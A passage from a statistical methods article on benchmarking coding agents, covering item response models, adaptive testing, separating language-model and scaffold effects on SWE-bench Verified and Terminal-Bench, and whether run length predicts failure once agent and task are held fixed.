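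Bulut replayed such tests using the recorded results of 166 SWE-bench Verified runs, with task difficulties estimated from other runs. The table shows how closely ability estimates from short tests correlated with those from all 500 tasks.

| Tasks in the test | Adaptive choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 25 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

With 25 tasks chosen adaptively, the predicted resolve rate was off by an average of 3.2 percentage points. With 25 tasks chosen at random, the error was 4.8 points when the model adjusted for their difficulty and 7.0 points when Bulut used only the share that passed. This gain matters because a full evaluation costs an average of $350 to $500, according to Ge and colleagues. But the first agents on a new benchmark can't benefit, because estimating the difficulties requires running many agents on many tasks.

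Ge and colleagues also used the model to put several leaderboards on a common scale. This is one way to compare agents tested on different benchmarks, since their resolve rates can't be compared directly. The same agent seldom appears on several benchmarks, but the same language models and scaffolds often do, and these link the leaderboards. On the common scale, the average difficulty was −0.87 for SWE-bench Verified, 0.41 for SWE-bench Pro and 2.91 for GSO, a benchmark of software speed improvements. An agent with θ = 0 would pass a task of average difficulty 70% of the time on SWE-bench Verified, 40% on SWE-bench Pro and 5% on GSO.

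However, it requires the strong assumption that a model and a scaffold each keep the same ability on every benchmark. A model trained heavily on Python bug fixes might violate this. When Ge and colleagues predicted results on SWE-bench Pro from the other three benchmarks, their best predictor reached an AUC of 0.696, compared with 0.571 for each model's average success rate and 0.913 for a fit that used the SWE-bench Pro results. They also had to predict the task difficulties, and errors in those predictions may account for much of the shortfall.

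### Separating the model from the scaffold

Most teams choose a language model and a scaffold together, so a comparison between two models on a leaderboard is often also a comparison between two scaffolds. Ge and colleagues try to separate them by writing an agent's ability as a sum:

θ = θ_model + θ_scaffold

This makes it possible to predict how a model will do in a scaffold it hasn't been tried in. In a test on agents whose model and scaffold had each appeared elsewhere, but not together, the AUC was 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.923 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Predicting from only the share of other agents that solved each task gave AUCs of 0.852 and 0.839, so most of the accuracy came from knowing which tasks are hard.

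Good predictions are only weak evidence that the two abilities add together. Ge and colleagues also tried other formulas, and using only the larger ability gave an AUC of 0.937, against 0.939 for the sum. The two formulas predict almost equally well, although they imply quite different things about how scaffolds work.

Bulut added a third part for each pair of model and scaffold, which allows a scaffold to suit one model better than another. He then estimated how much of the variance in ability came from each part. The "connected core" includes only models that appear with at least two scaffolds and scaffolds that appear with at least two models.

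| Data | Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, connected core | 35 | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, connected core | 98 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The first row is the least trustworthy. Of the 111 models on SWE-bench Verified, 93 appear in only one scaffold, and if that scaffold was used with no other model, the data can't separate their effects. The split then depends largely on the statistical model's assumptions about the spread of abilities. The core avoids this problem but is small, and its 95% interval for the scaffold's share runs from 2% to 39%, which just includes the 38% from all runs. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 result is more convincing because over half of the models appear in more than one scaffold and most runs include five attempts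 per task.

Terminal-Bench can also be used to check the separation, because its creators ran many models in a single scaffold, Terminus 2. Ge and colleagues found a correlation of 0.974 between the models' estimated abilities and their abilities in that scaffold, but their estimates included the Terminus 2 runs. Bulut left those runs out and still found a correlation of 0.95 across 25 models.

Two corrupted files would have distorted Bulut's results. One submission reported a resolve rate of 69.6%, but its file marked every task as unresolved. Another reported 52.8%, but its file marked 89.8% of tasks as unresolved. Including these two runs raised the variance for the model-scaffold pair from 0.29 to 1.67, because the statistical model treated them as extremely poor pairings. Bulut caught the errors by comparing each file's total with the reported rate, which requires no statistical model.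 He could do this for only 41 of the 168 runs, since the others reported no rate.

### Scaffolds that help one model and hurt another

Liu, Liu and colleagues give more weight to the particular pairing of model and scaffold. Across nine scaffolds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a difference of 29.8 percentage points. They also found that the gap between two scaffolds depended on the model in six of nine comparisons, after correcting for multiple tests.

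Some of these differences could arise even if model and scaffold abilities add perfectly. EPAM's scaffold beat SWE-agent by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 51 with Claude 4 Sonnet. The gap could be smaller with Claude 4 Sonnet because the same advantage in logits produces a smaller gain in tasks solved when a model already passes most of them.

Reversals are harder to explain with an additive model, which ranks two scaffolds in the same order whichever language model they use. With GPT-4o, EPAM's scaffold solved 26% of the tasks, while Agentless and AutoCodeRover, two other scaffolds, solved 38% to 39%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, EPAM's scaffold solved more tasks than either of them.

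But the reversal depends on EPAM's scaffold beating Agentless with Claude, and the evidence for that is weak. Liu, Liu and colleagues report a swing of 15.1 points between the two scaffolds, and 12 or 13 of those points come from GPT-4o, so EPAM's lead with Claude was only 2 or 3 points. EPAM's Claude result is also an average of three submissions that solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, presumably because EPAM kept changing its scaffold. The significance tests account for chance differences between tasks, not for changes between submissions. EPAM's scaffold clearly worked poorly with GPT-4o, but its lead with Claude could depend on which version we count.

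Bulut's results are compatible with both studies. His tests also reject a purely additive model, but the departure from additivity is small on average. When he compared pairs of models in the same two scaffolds, the order of the models reversed in only 2 of 15 cases, and the gaps were small in both. A ranking of models therefore seems reasonably safe to carry from one scaffold to another, but applying a ranking of scaffolds to a different model seems riskier.

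A plain average predicts the resolve rate of a new pairing of language model and scaffold about as well as the full statistical model does. Bulut held out 36 SWE-bench Verified runs whose language model and scaffold had appeared separately in the remaining data but never together. His statistical model's predictions were off by an average of 7.4 points, compared with 7.2 for the average of the same language model's other runs. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, his statistical model did slightly better than the plain average, with an error of 4.1 points against 4.9.

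### Leaders that solve nearly the same tasks

The top agents on SWE-bench Verified have such similar results that no scoring method can establish their order. When Liu, Liu and colleagues retrieved the leaderboard in July 2026, the two leading submissions had each solved 396 tasks. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so their results differed on the other 164.

They compared each submission in the top thirty with the one below it using McNemar's test, which checks whether the tasks that only one of the two agents solved are split between them more unevenly than chance would produce. None of the 29 pairs differed significantly. In the typical pair, the agents' results differed on 61 tasks, but their totals differed by only one.

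The Rasch comparison of two agents uses the same counts of tasks that only one of them solved, so it separates them no better. If one agent alone solves 31 tasks and the other alone solves 30, the estimated gap is ln(31/30) = 0.03 logits, with a standard error of 0.26. More tasks can help if the agents truly differ. On the full SWE-bench test set of 2,294 tasks, where submissions scored between 0.2% and 52.6%, the same test separated 14 of 23 neighboring pairs.

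Discrimination estimates could lead a benchmark designer to choose the wrong tasks for comparing the newest agents. In the 2PL that Liu, Liu and colleagues fitted, average discrimination was higher for tasks on which the top ten agents all got the same result (2.52) than for tasks on which their results differed (1.82). Tasks in the first group separate old agents from new ones very well, but they can't separate the newest agents from each other. Someone choosing between a few current agents would do better to count the tasks on which those agents' results differ.

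Dropping the tasks on which leading agents agree doesn't help distinguish neighboring agents either. When Liu, Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty agents on the 209 tasks where the top twenty disagreed, the spread in scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but still no neighboring pair differed significantly.

Liu, Liu and colleagues also found that, in a typical pair of leading agents, the stronger one solved 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker one solved. The expected figure would be 77.4% if solved tasks were scattered at random, and they interpret the excess as convergence. But that baseline treats every task as equally hard. Suppose we ran two independent copies of the invented agent that passes 82% of easy tasks and 18% of hard ones. Each would solve half of the tasks, so the baseline would be 50%, but on average each would solve 70% of the tasks the other solved. Some of the reported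 excess must therefore come from differences in task difficulty. A fairer baseline would be the overlap that a fitted Rasch model predicts.

### Steps per solved task

Developers also compare agents on how much work they need, which can differ greatly. On the benchmark in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), the median run took 33 steps for GPT-6 Astra and 160 for Claude Opus 5.5, although Astra's score was 95% of Opus's. The tasks each agent solves can distort such comparisons, even when every agent attempts the same benchmark.

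A natural measure is the average length of an agent's successful runs, but it penalizes agents that solve harder tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. A weak agent takes 20 steps on each easy task and 40 on each hard one, and a strong agent takes 10% fewer on both.

| | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Average steps per solved run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 80 at 20 steps | 10 at 40 steps | 22.2 |
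| Strong agent | 90 at 18 steps | 60 at 36 steps | 25.2 |

The strong agent is faster on every task, but its average successful run is 13% longer than the other agent's because 40% of its successes are on hard tasks. If we compare the two agents only on tasks that both solved, the strong agent correctly comes out 10% faster.

Averaging over all runs avoids this problem on a complete benchmark, but it also counts how long each agent persists with tasks it fails. This can change which agent looks more efficient. On TAE-Bench, the Pro version of MiMo averaged about 45 tool calls per run across all 191 tasks, and the Flash version about 42. On the 102 tasks that both solved, however, Liu, Tan and colleagues found that Pro made fewer calls, 28.5 compared with Flash's 33.1.

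Tasks that both agents solved tend to be easy, and restricting the comparison to them ignores the tokens agents use when they fail. *Beyond the Final Answer* (2025) warns of survivorship bias for this reason. To address it, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models in the OpenHands scaffold on SWE-bench Verified and compared token use separately on the 230 tasks that every model solved and the 100 that every model failed. The models ranked in much the same order on both sets, so the differences between them didn't come from which tasks each one solved. The increase in token use on the failed set varied more, from less than half a million extra tokens per task for GPT-5 to about two million for Kimi K2.

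A buyer may care most about the total cost, including failed runs, divided by the number of tasks solved. In the invented example, this is 67 steps per solved task for the weak agent and 36 for the strong one. But the measure is only fair if both agents attempted the same tasks, and steps can be a poor substitute for cost. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), the OpenCode scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, with only about 1.2 times as many turns. Some of that gap may arise because the scaffolds count tokens differently.

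When agents have attempted different tasks, a regression can account for each task's typical token use. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) used this method to compare programming languages. Five models each solved 100 programming problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, and the regression compared the languages on the same problem. OCaml took 1.28 to 1.69 times as many tokens as Python, depending on the model, while the choice of problem explained 73% to 97% of the variance in token use. Because every model attempted every problem in every language, the adjustment mainly made the estimates more precise. In a comparison of agents, it could also correct the bias that arises when they have attempted different tasks.

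This regression needs no pass-fail results or estimate of ability. It is probably a better way to compare efficiency than adjusting for Rasch difficulty, because two tasks with the same pass rate can require very different amounts of work. Human difficulty ratings would also be a poor substitute, since Bai and colleagues found that 11.1% of the tasks rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task rated at under 15 minutes.

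## Testing run length with agent and task both held fixed

A regression can adjust token use for the task without using any passes or failures. An ordinary item response model uses passes and failures but not run length, so it can't show whether task difficulty confounds the link between run length and failure. A researcher can add run length to the model as a predictor, but the result depends on which runs the model compares.

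### The same fit whatever the lengths

The likelihood of a response matrix depends only on the 1s and 0s, the abilities and the difficulties, so shuffling the step counts among the cells would not change any estimate, standard error or measure of fit.

The invented agent from the first section takes 20 steps on easy tasks and 40 on hard ones, so its failed runs are 54% longer than its passed runs. If it instead took 40 steps on easy tasks and 20 on hard ones, its failed runs would average 23.6 steps and its passed runs 36.4, making failed runs 35% shorter. The passes and failures are identical in both versions, so a Rasch model would place the hard tasks about 3.0 logits above the easy ones either way. A 2PL would also give the same results for both versions, as would Bulut's model of language models and scaffolds, whose equation has no term for run length.

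A researcher could still compare the fitted difficulties with each task's average run length and find that harder tasks have longer runs. With complete data, the researcher could find this equally well from plain pass rates. Either way, the researcher must already suspect that length matters.

### Adding length as a predictor

The simplest extension of the Rasch model has one extra term:

logit P(pass) = θᵢ − bⱼ + γxᵢⱼ

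Here x is the natural logarithm of the number of steps that agent i took on task j. Doubling the length of a run adds 0.69 to x, which multiplies the odds of passing by 2 to the power γ. A run twice as long therefore has 29% lower odds of passing if γ is −0.5, and 41% higher odds if γ is 0.5. If γ is 0, length does not help predict the outcome once we know the agent and the task. An item response model with added predictors such as x is called an explanatory item response model.

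The logarithm keeps a few very long runs from dominating the estimate. It also helps when scaffolds count steps differently. If one scaffold records three steps where another records one, x is higher by about ln 3 in every run by an agent using the first scaffold. That agent's θ can absorb this constant shift, so it doesn't affect γ.

The abilities have a slightly different meaning in this model because θ compares agents at equal run length. If a strong agent passes some tasks because its runs are long and careful, the length term, not θ, accounts for part of that success. The abilities are therefore unsuitable for a leaderboard.

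### Three reasons a run can be long

A run may be long because the agent usually takes many steps, because the task usually requires many, or because the run itself was unusual. Suppose a typical run takes 40 steps, one agent usually takes 1.5 times as many steps as other agents, and one task usually requires twice as many as other tasks. We would expect this agent to take 40 × 1.5 × 2 = 120 steps on this task. If it takes 90, the run is 25% shorter than expected.

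In logarithms, the multiplication becomes a sum:

xᵢⱼ = x̄ + aᵢ + tⱼ + rᵢⱼ

The overall average is x̄, the agent's usual departure from it is a, the task's is t, and r is the remainder. In the example, a = ln 1.5, t = ln 2 and r = ln 0.75. Each part can have its own coefficient:

logit P(pass) = θᵢ − bⱼ + γ_A aᵢ + γ_T tⱼ + γ_R rᵢⱼ

| Coefficient | What it compares | Meaning of a negative value |
|---|---|---|
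| γ_A | Agents with other agents | Agents that usually take more steps pass less often |
| γ_T | Tasks with other tasks | Tasks that usually take more steps are harder |
| γ_R | A run with the length expected for its agent and task | Runs that are unusually long for their agent and task pass less often |

A developer watching a run on a known task needs γ_R, but neither published comparison isolates it. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared one agent's runs across tasks (Approach A), where lengths differed because of both t and r, and different agents' runs on the same task (Approach B), where lengths differed because of both a and r.

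The three coefficients can easily have different signs. We expect γ_T to be negative on most benchmarks because hard tasks tend to need more work, but we have no such expectation for γ_A. In *DeployBench* (2026), where agents set up the software behind research papers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro had the longest runs, at about 58 steps, but both did worse than GPT-5.3-Codex, which averaged 44.5.

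Differences between agents can also produce most of an association with length. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026) graded the conclusions that agents wrote after studying a codebase. Longer conclusions scored higher for relevance, with a correlation of 0.53, or about 28% of the variance in scores. But some models wrote much more than others, and after controls for the language model, the experimental condition, the type of task and the repository, length explained only a further 1.6% of the variance.

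### How strong agents could cause the reversal

Suppose two agents have abilities of 1.5 and −1.5, and every task has a difficulty of 0. The stronger agent passes 82% of the tasks and the weaker one passes 18%. The stronger agent always takes 30 steps and the weaker one 20, whether they pass or fail, so length has no effect on the outcome.

A comparison within tasks can use only the tasks that one agent passes and the other fails. The chance that only the stronger agent passes is 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.67, and the chance that only the weaker one passes is 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.03. So when exactly one agent passes, 95% of the time it is the stronger one, whose run is longer. On these tasks, passed runs average 29.5 steps and failed runs 20.5, so passed runs are 44% longer even though every task is equally hard and extra steps don't affect whether a run passes.

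A much smaller difference in steps between the agents could match the published reversal. If the agents had the same abilities as before and the stronger one took only 12% more steps than the weaker one, passed runs would be 11% longer than failed runs, as in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data. Their 19 agents are a more complicated mixture, so the example shows only that the reversal could arise this way.

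Some of their other results make this explanation plausible. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the language model, OpenHands had a median run of 60 steps and solved 70.4% of the tasks, while SWE-agent had a median of 56 and solved 66.6%. The better agents in the collection also spent a larger share of their runs on validation, which probably made the runs longer. A table of each agent's average run length and resolve rate would be a quick way to check this explanation.

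### What each explanation predicts

The published comparisons rule out some simple explanations but not others. The table is based on the assumption that harder tasks take more steps and that this effect outweighs all others in any comparison across tasks.

| Explanation | Same agent, different tasks | Same task, different agents | Agent and task both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty alone | Failed runs longer | No difference | No difference |
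| Difficulty, and stronger agents take more steps | Failed runs longer | Passed runs longer | No difference |
| Difficulty, and extra steps go with success | Failed runs longer | Passed runs longer | Passed runs longer |
| Difficulty, and failing agents get stuck | Failed runs longer | Failed runs longer | Failed runs longer |

Mehtiyev and Assunção found that failed runs were longer than successful ones across tasks, but shorter within a task. Task difficulty can't explain both results, either alone or combined only with agents getting stuck. But the results are equally consistent with strong agents taking more steps in general and with longer runs succeeding more often for the same agent and task. Agents may also get stuck when they fail, with strong agents taking enough extra steps on every task to hide the effect. So γ_R could be zero, positive or negative, and we can only find out which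 by comparing runs with both agent and task held fixed.

*What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) matches each failed run with a successful run on the same task and finds the first point where the two go to different functions in the code. The failed run typically continued for about 20 steps after that point. If the successful runs finished much sooner after it, and both runs in each pair came from the same agent, this would be evidence that failing agents get stuck.

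### Two agents and 80 tasks

Even with only one run per cell, we can separate length from ability if the agents' relative lengths vary from task to task. Under the model with a single γ, the task's difficulty cancels when we compare two agents, just as it did without length:

ln(odds that only A passes, not only B) = θ_A − θ_B + γ(x_A − x_B)

In the earlier example, agent A alone passed 60 tasks and agent B alone passed 20, which gave A odds of 3 to 1. Suppose A's run was about as long as B's on 44 of these 80 tasks and about twice as long on the other 36.

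| | Only A passes | Only B passes | Odds in A's favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of similar length | 36 | 8 | 4.5 |
| A's run twice as long | 24 | 12 | 2.0 |

A still does better than B when A's runs are twice as long, but its advantage is smaller. Doubling A's relative length multiplies its odds by 2.0/4.5 = 0.44, so γ is ln 0.44 / ln 2 ≈ −1.2. If length had no effect, the odds would be about 3 in both rows.

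Eighty tasks are too few to rule out chance as the cause of the difference, because the 95% interval for the multiplier (0.16 to 1.25) includes 1. More agents would help because each pair provides another comparison.

This method fails if one agent always takes exactly 1.5 times as many steps as the other. The difference in log length is then the same on every task, so the data can't separate its effect from the difference in ability. An ability gap of 3 logits with no length effect would fit as well as a gap of 2 logits with γ = 2.5. The test depends on variation in r, the part of length that neither the agent nor the task explains.

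### Conditional logistic regression

Conditional logistic regression extends this comparison to any number of agents. For each task, it takes the number of passes as given and calculates how likely it was that these particular agents would be the ones to pass. If only one agent passed task j, the probability that it was agent i is

exp(θᵢ + γxᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(θₘ + γxₘⱼ)

where the sum in the denominator covers all the agents. For example, suppose three equally able agents took 20, 40 and 80 steps, and γ is −1. Their chances of being the one that passed are 57%, 29% and 14%. The task's difficulty doesn't appear in the formula because it affects all three equally.

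This method suits the 19-agent data well. It doesn't estimate task difficulties, so it avoids the confounding that remains when those estimates are imprecise. It needs a separate ability for each agent, but each ability is estimated from hundreds of tasks. Leaving the abilities out would repeat Approach B in a more elaborate form, and strong agents that take more steps would again make long runs look successful. The 84 uncontested tasks contribute nothing to the estimate.

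Matching tasks by pass count is simpler than the regression and needs only a spreadsheet. The researcher sorts the 416 contested tasks into 18 groups by the number of agents that passed them, from 1 to 18, and compares the lengths of each agent's passed and failed runs within each group. Under the Rasch model, this removes confounding by both the task's difficulty and its usual run length. The estimates are noisier than those from the regression, because tasks with the same pass count may require very different numbers of steps, and each agent has only about 23 tasks per group. But if failed runs were longer for most agents in most groups, that would be good evidence of a negative γ_R.

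### Agent and task dummies

Another option is ordinary logistic regression with an indicator (dummy variable) for every agent and every task. The indicators absorb everything constant about an agent or a task, including its usual run length. Only r then contributes to the estimate of γ, so γ measures the link between run length and failure with agent and task both held fixed.

However, using dummies is a form of joint maximum likelihood, which exaggerates effects when there are few agents. With two agents, it would double the estimate of γ, just as it doubled the ability gap in the earlier example. With 19 agents, the exaggeration should be only 5% or 6%. Dummies are therefore acceptable for Mehtiyev and Assunção's data but would be a poor choice with three or four agents.

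### Random effects and Mundlak's device

A researcher could also add run length to the mixed-effects regression that Bulut used. But the standard version assumes that the random effects, here agent ability and task difficulty, are unrelated to the predictors. For run length, this means assuming that hard tasks don't take more steps than easy ones, yet researchers suspected a confounder because hard tasks do take more steps.

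The resulting estimate of γ is a weighted mixture of the comparison within tasks and the comparison between tasks. The formula for linear models gives a rough idea of the weights. If task difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, and log run length varies as much within tasks as between them, the comparison between tasks gets about 7% of the weight with 19 agents and about a third with three. The estimate also mixes in the comparison between agents, but much less, because each agent has about 500 runs.

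In 1978, the economist Yair Mundlak proposed adding each task's and each agent's average log length to the regression as predictors. These averages account for the differences between tasks and between agents, so the coefficient on x estimates γ_R. The coefficient on the task average estimates γ_T − γ_R. If it is clearly different from zero, the original assumption was wrong.

Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) made a similar correction in *Dude, Where's My State?*, a study of agents that miss information. OpenHands shortens long outputs, which sometimes hides a line of code that the human fix changed. In 3,592 runs on 676 tasks, agents that later saw the hidden line before their first edit passed 48.5% of the time, compared with 35.8% for agents that didn't. The odds of passing for agents that didn't see the line were about 0.59 times the odds for those that did. With random effects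 for tasks and controls for the size of the files and the fix, this ratio rose to 0.89. When they added the share of each task's runs in which the agent never saw the line, it rose to 0.94, with an interval from 0.71 to 1.26. Most of the original gap evidently came from differences between tasks, and the random effects had removed most but perhaps not all of the influence of those differences.

### An agent's own weak spots

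None of these methods can fully replace repeated runs. They hold the agent's general ability and the task's general difficulty fixed, but a task may be especially hard for one agent. An agent that is weak at numerical code may take unusually many steps on numerical tasks and fail them. Its runs on those tasks would have a large r and a low pass rate, and γ_R would be negative even if length and outcome were unrelated among its runs on any one task.

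Such differences are probably common. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) compared how often Qwen3.5 solved each of 7,102 tasks in SWE-agent and in OpenHands. The rank correlation between the two sets of solve rates was only 0.67. Some of the disagreement must be due to chance, because the study estimated each rate from a limited number of attempts, but some tasks may well be harder in one scaffold than in the other.

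A researcher could reduce the problem by adding predictors for known specialties, such as a separate ability for each agent on Django tasks, but unknown specialties would still distort γ_R.

### Repeated runs of one agent on one task

Repeated runs solve this problem because the agent's particular strengths and weaknesses are the same in every run. The analyst compares each agent's passed and failed runs on the same task, so only agent-task pairs with both outcomes can be used, and these are a minority. *Continue or Restart?* found an intraclass correlation of at least 0.71 in all four collections it examined, so roughly 70% or more of the variation in outcomes was between tasks.

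*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated runs to study how well failure can be predicted. Assunção co-authored both this paper and the 19-agent study. In one example, an agent attempted two Django tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only these success rates has an AUC of 0.90 across the 20 runs, but 0.50 within either task, because it gives all ten runs of a task the same score.

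An agent using the Laguna-XS.2 model attempted each of 500 SWE-bench tasks ten times. A length-based predictor used the number of tokens and turns so far, measured after one, three, five and ten turns. Across tasks, it did better than a predictor trained on the model's internal activations. Among runs of the same task, its AUC was between 0.502 and 0.503, barely better than chance.

The test supports a narrower conclusion than the one Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues draw, which is that run length provides "essentially no within-task discrimination" once the agent and task are fixed. At turn five, every run has had five turns, so the predictor could only compare how many tokens those turns had used. A run that will stop at turn 12 and one that will continue to turn 80 may have similar token counts at that point. The test also excluded the longest runs, those of more than 16,000 tokens, to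 save memory. It shows that heavy early token use is not a warning sign of failure for this agent, but provides little evidence about total length.

The paper's other results are more compatible with an effect of total length. A predictor that used many features of the complete run, including turn counts and message lengths, reached a within-task AUC of 0.656 on runs from the same source. Total length may have contributed, but so could repeated commands or error messages. On runs by Qwen3-Coder in OpenHands, a published monitor had an AUC below 0.58 even when it had seen the whole run. Final length alone had an AUC of 0.614 on SWE-agent runs, but the paper doesn't specify whether that figure compares runs within tasks.

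They also trained a conditional logistic regression to rank runs by the same agent on the same task, using features of each run's early turns. Its AUC was 0.526 after one turn and 0.547 after five. Fitting the same kind of model with final log length as the only predictor would estimate γ_R directly.

### Time and success in human tests

Educational researchers have fitted models like this for years, using time instead of steps. Goldhammer, Naumann and colleagues (2014), in *The time on task effect in reading and problem solving*, analyzed the answers of 1,020 German adults to 49 reading tasks and 18 problem-solving tasks, such as finding suitable job advertisements on simulated websites. They used a Rasch model with random effects for people and tasks, and added the logarithm of the time each person spent on each task.

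| | Reading | Problem solving |
|---|---|---|
| Average coefficient of log time | −0.61 | 0.56 |
| Standard deviation across tasks | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Correlation with how easy the task is | −0.39 | −0.61 |
| Correlation with the person's skill | −0.65 | −0.79 |

Doubling the time spent on a task was associated with about 35% lower odds of success in reading and about 47% higher odds in problem solving. Goldhammer and colleagues attribute the difference to how routine the work is. Skilled readers do much of the work automatically, so a slow answer is a sign that the reader is struggling. Solving an unfamiliar problem requires deliberate steps, and someone who rushes is likely to skip some.

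The coefficients vary widely around their averages. If they follow a normal distribution, time had a positive coefficient for about a fifth of the reading tasks and a negative one for more than a quarter of the problem-solving tasks. A single γ would describe neither a good reader on an easy task, for whom the coefficient was −1.90, nor a poor reader on a hard task, for whom it was 0.55.

Goldhammer and colleagues also warn that a single coefficient for time is hard to interpret, because it partly reflects whether skilled people are fast and whether hard tasks take longer, so they let the coefficient vary by task or by person. But within a task, their model still compares fast people with slow people, as Approach B compares different agents. They didn't add each person's average time to the model, which is Mundlak's device, so part of the negative coefficient in reading may reflect that good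 readers are faster in general.

We can't predict the sign of the coefficient for coding agents from the human results. Fixing a bug looks more like problem solving than reading, which would suggest a positive coefficient, but an agent's run length depends partly on its scaffold's rules and limits, whereas a person can decide to stop and check an answer. The human results do suggest that γ_R may vary with both difficulty and ability, so the model should allow for this, for example by letting the coefficient of r differ between agents and change with task difficulty.

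There is some evidence that the link between run length and failure varies between agents. Across 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that failures were easier to predict within a task for weaker models, with an AUC of 0.832 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. These predictors used many features besides length, but the result suggests that a rule based on weak agents' runs might be useless for strong ones.

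### The nearest published fit

No published study seems to have fitted this model to coding-agent runs and reported the coefficient of run length. Mehrotra and colleagues came closest, with a conditional logistic regression on 4,574 runs at SWE-bench Verified tasks. They included effects for the task and the language model, and the logarithm of the run's total tokens. All the models used the same scaffold, so the model effect is also an agent effect. They were testing whether failing agents wait longer before returning to an important file, so length was only a control, and they don't report its coefficient.

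Each doubling of the wait was associated with 18% higher odds of failure when the regression included length and 10% higher odds when it didn't. If longer runs also have longer waits, as seems likely, this difference suggests that longer runs failed less often for a given model and task. But this evidence is much too weak to determine the sign of γ_R, because the 95% interval for the 18% figure extends from 1.5% lower odds to 43% higher, and adding any useful predictor to a logistic regression tends to increase the other coefficients.

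The data also seem to contain an error. One of the nine models, Gemini 3 Pro, appears to have solved all 500 tasks, although the best submission in Bulut's collection solved 79.2%. One of the two corrupted files that Bulut found came from a Gemini 3 Pro run in the same scaffold. The error probably had little effect on this regression, because a model that always passes gets an extremely high ability estimate and its runs have almost no influence on the other coefficients.

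Mehtiyev and Assunção's collection is probably large enough for a useful estimate, with about 7,900 runs on the 416 contested tasks. If the typical run is within a factor of 1.5 of its expected length, r has a standard deviation of about 0.4. If P(1 − P) also averages 0.12, the standard error of γ_R would be about 0.08, and the 95% interval for the effect of doubling a run's length would extend about 12% either side of the estimated odds ratio. The true interval would be somewhat wider because several agents share a language model.

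## Modelling run length as a second outcome

Adding run length to the equation for passing treats it as a predictor. It can instead have its own equation, so that each run has two outcomes, whether it passed and how long it took. Educational testers have tried both approaches with response times. In 1987, Edward Roskam added the logarithm of time to the Rasch model with a coefficient of 1, so that doubling the time on a question doubles the odds of a correct answer. In *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling*, van der Linden (2009) contrasts such combined models with a tradition that keeps time and accuracy apart, and proposes separate models with linked parameters. For coding agents, the link between a task's difficulty and the time it takes is the suspected confounder of run length and failure.

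### Two equations and two correlations

The standard model comes from van der Linden's *A Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Accuracy on Test Items* (2007). It has an item response part for success and a log-normal part for time, which means that the logarithms of the times follow a normal distribution. Any item response model can fill the first part. With the Rasch model, and steps in place of seconds, the two equations are

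logit P(pass) = θᵢ − bⱼ

ln Tᵢⱼ = βⱼ − τᵢ + εᵢⱼ

T is the number of steps in a run, β is the task's length intensity (how long its runs tend to be, whichever agent attempts it), τ is the agent's speed, and ε is the residual. If a task has β = ln 60 and an agent has τ = 0.2, we expect a run of about 60 × e^(−0.2) = 49 steps. The previous section split log length into the same three parts, but here a high τ means short runs.

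The model links outcome and run length through two correlations, one across tasks and one across agents. The correlation between task difficulty b and task length β is the confounder. If it is positive, harder tasks tend to have longer runs, so an agent's failed runs will be longer on average than its passed runs even if length has no effect on the outcome. The correlation between agent ability θ and agent speed τ can produce the reversal within tasks. If it is negative, stronger agents tend to take more steps, so the passed runs on any one task will tend to be the longer ones.

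To see how large these effects could be, suppose that ability and difficulty both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 logits. An agent at θ = 0 then fails tasks that are on average 1.59 logits (1.06 standard deviations) harder than those it passes. If length intensity has a standard deviation of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.5 with difficulty, the failed runs are longer by 1.06 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.21 on the log scale, or about 24%. The same calculation applies to a single task at b = 0, with ability replacing difficulty and speed replacing length intensity. If speed has a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of −0.5 with ability, the passed runs are about 11% longer.

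| Correlation | Same agent, different tasks | Same task, different agents |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty and length intensity: 0.5 | Failed runs 24% longer | No effect |
| Ability and speed: −0.5 | No effect | Passed runs 11% longer |

Two moderate correlations are therefore enough to reproduce both of Mehtiyev and Assunção's results, even though run length in the example has no effect on whether a run passes.

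Their data would give a much better estimate of the correlation across tasks than of the one across agents. Even if we knew every ability, difficulty and speed exactly, a correlation of 0.5 across 500 tasks would have a 95% interval from 0.43 to 0.56, while a correlation of −0.5 across 19 agents would have one from −0.78 to −0.06. The interval for agents would be wider still because some of them share a language model.

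In a 2005 report version of the same work, van der Linden warns against using a correlation between people to describe what happens within one person. Anyone who hurries tends to make more mistakes, yet the fastest people in a population may also be the most accurate. He argues that models like Roskam's mix these two levels. Likewise, a negative correlation between ability and speed across a collection of agents doesn't show what one of them would gain from taking more steps.

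### Longer reasoning from abler models

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, applied van der Linden's approach to language models, with the length of the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) in place of response time. With b written as a difficulty, their equations are

P(correct) = Φ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))

ln Tᵢⱼ = ωⱼ − φⱼτᵢ + εᵢⱼ

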